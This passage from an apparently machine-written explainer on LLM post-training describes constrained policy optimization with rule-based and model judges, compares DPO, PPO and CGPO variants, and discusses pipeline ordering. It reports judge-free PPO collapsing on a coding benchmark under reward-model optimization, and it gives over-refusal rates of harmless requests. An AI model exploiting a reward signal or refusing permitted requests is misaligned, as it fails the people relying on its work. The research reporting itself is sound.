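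At each step, the policy generates several outputs per prompt, and a set of judges tests them. Some judges are programs that check mathematical answers, run unit tests on code and check whether outputs follow more than 30 kinds of precise instruction. Others are language models that check for factual errors, unsafe content and refusals of harmless requests. An output that fails any of the judges assigned to its task counts as a violation, even if its reward is high.

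The researchers tried three ways to update the policy:

- A policy-gradient method sets the reward of every violation to zero.
- A ranking method applies supervised training to the highest-scoring output that passes.
- An online form of DPO prefers the highest-scoring pass to the lowest-scoring failure.

If every output passes, the DPO version uses the lowest-scoring one as the rejected output, so the policy can still learn about quality from easy prompts. If every output fails, it skips the prompt. Unlike the Lagrangian methods in the previous section, none of the three methods here needs a multiplier that changes during training.

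Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.0-70B on five kinds of task at once. HumanEval tests programming, here without examples in the prompt, and the last two rows are error rates:

| Measure | DPO | PPO | CGPO, policy gradient | CGPO, ranking | CGPO, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| IFEval | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
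| Safety violations | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

PPO, which had the reward model but no judges, almost completely failed the programming test. It still scored 66% when the prompt included four examples, so the model could still program. The judges seem to have prevented this failure. When the researchers removed them from the policy-gradient version, its programming scores also fell sharply after about 180 steps.

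The online DPO version was the weakest of the three on most measures and followed instructions less well than DPO on fixed data, so training on fresh outputs does not guarantee a better result. The other two versions may have improved on IFEval partly because the training judge tested the same kind of instruction.

In the ideal solution, every output meets all constraints, but a trained model can fall short. Xu and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the violation rate of the policy-gradient version approaches zero with enough training. After 600 steps, that version still gave unsafe answers to 5% of the adversarial test prompts. A developer who can't accept any detectable violations would have to run the judges again on each output before delivering it.

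### Where DPO belongs in the training sequence

Developers can use DPO as a stage before online training. Tulu 3's published sequence is supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Xu and colleagues also ran 3,000 steps of DPO between supervised fine-tuning and 600 steps of online training. But *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence that goes directly from supervised training to reinforcement learning on the checker's result, without DPO.

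One reason to include DPO is that it uses existing preference data directly. In the CGPO experiments, starting the online stage from the DPO model gave better results than starting from the supervised model on every benchmark except grade-school mathematics.

DPO can also supply the mix of passes and failures that reinforcement learning needs. With 8 outputs per prompt and a pass rate of 2%, only 15% of prompts would give at least one pass and one failure. If DPO raised the pass rate to 20%, 83% of prompts would. At a pass rate of 95%, the share would fall to 34%, because most prompts would have no failures.

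Too much DPO can hinder later online training. When Xu and colleagues started the online stage from a model trained with 14,000 steps of DPO, its scores were higher at first but ended no better than those of the other runs, and some fell late in training. They suggest that the heavily trained model explored too little to keep improving.

The order of the tasks matters too. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train one model on chat and then on mathematics, and another in the opposite order. The model trained on mathematics last solved 54.7% of Math500, while the one trained on chat last solved only 33.3%. The second result was well below the untrained model's 47.4%, because the reward model did not reward it for keeping its mathematical skill. Training on both tasks at once reached 57.3%. This supports putting checkable tasks in the final stage or mixing them into it, at least when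 an earlier stage used only a learned reward.
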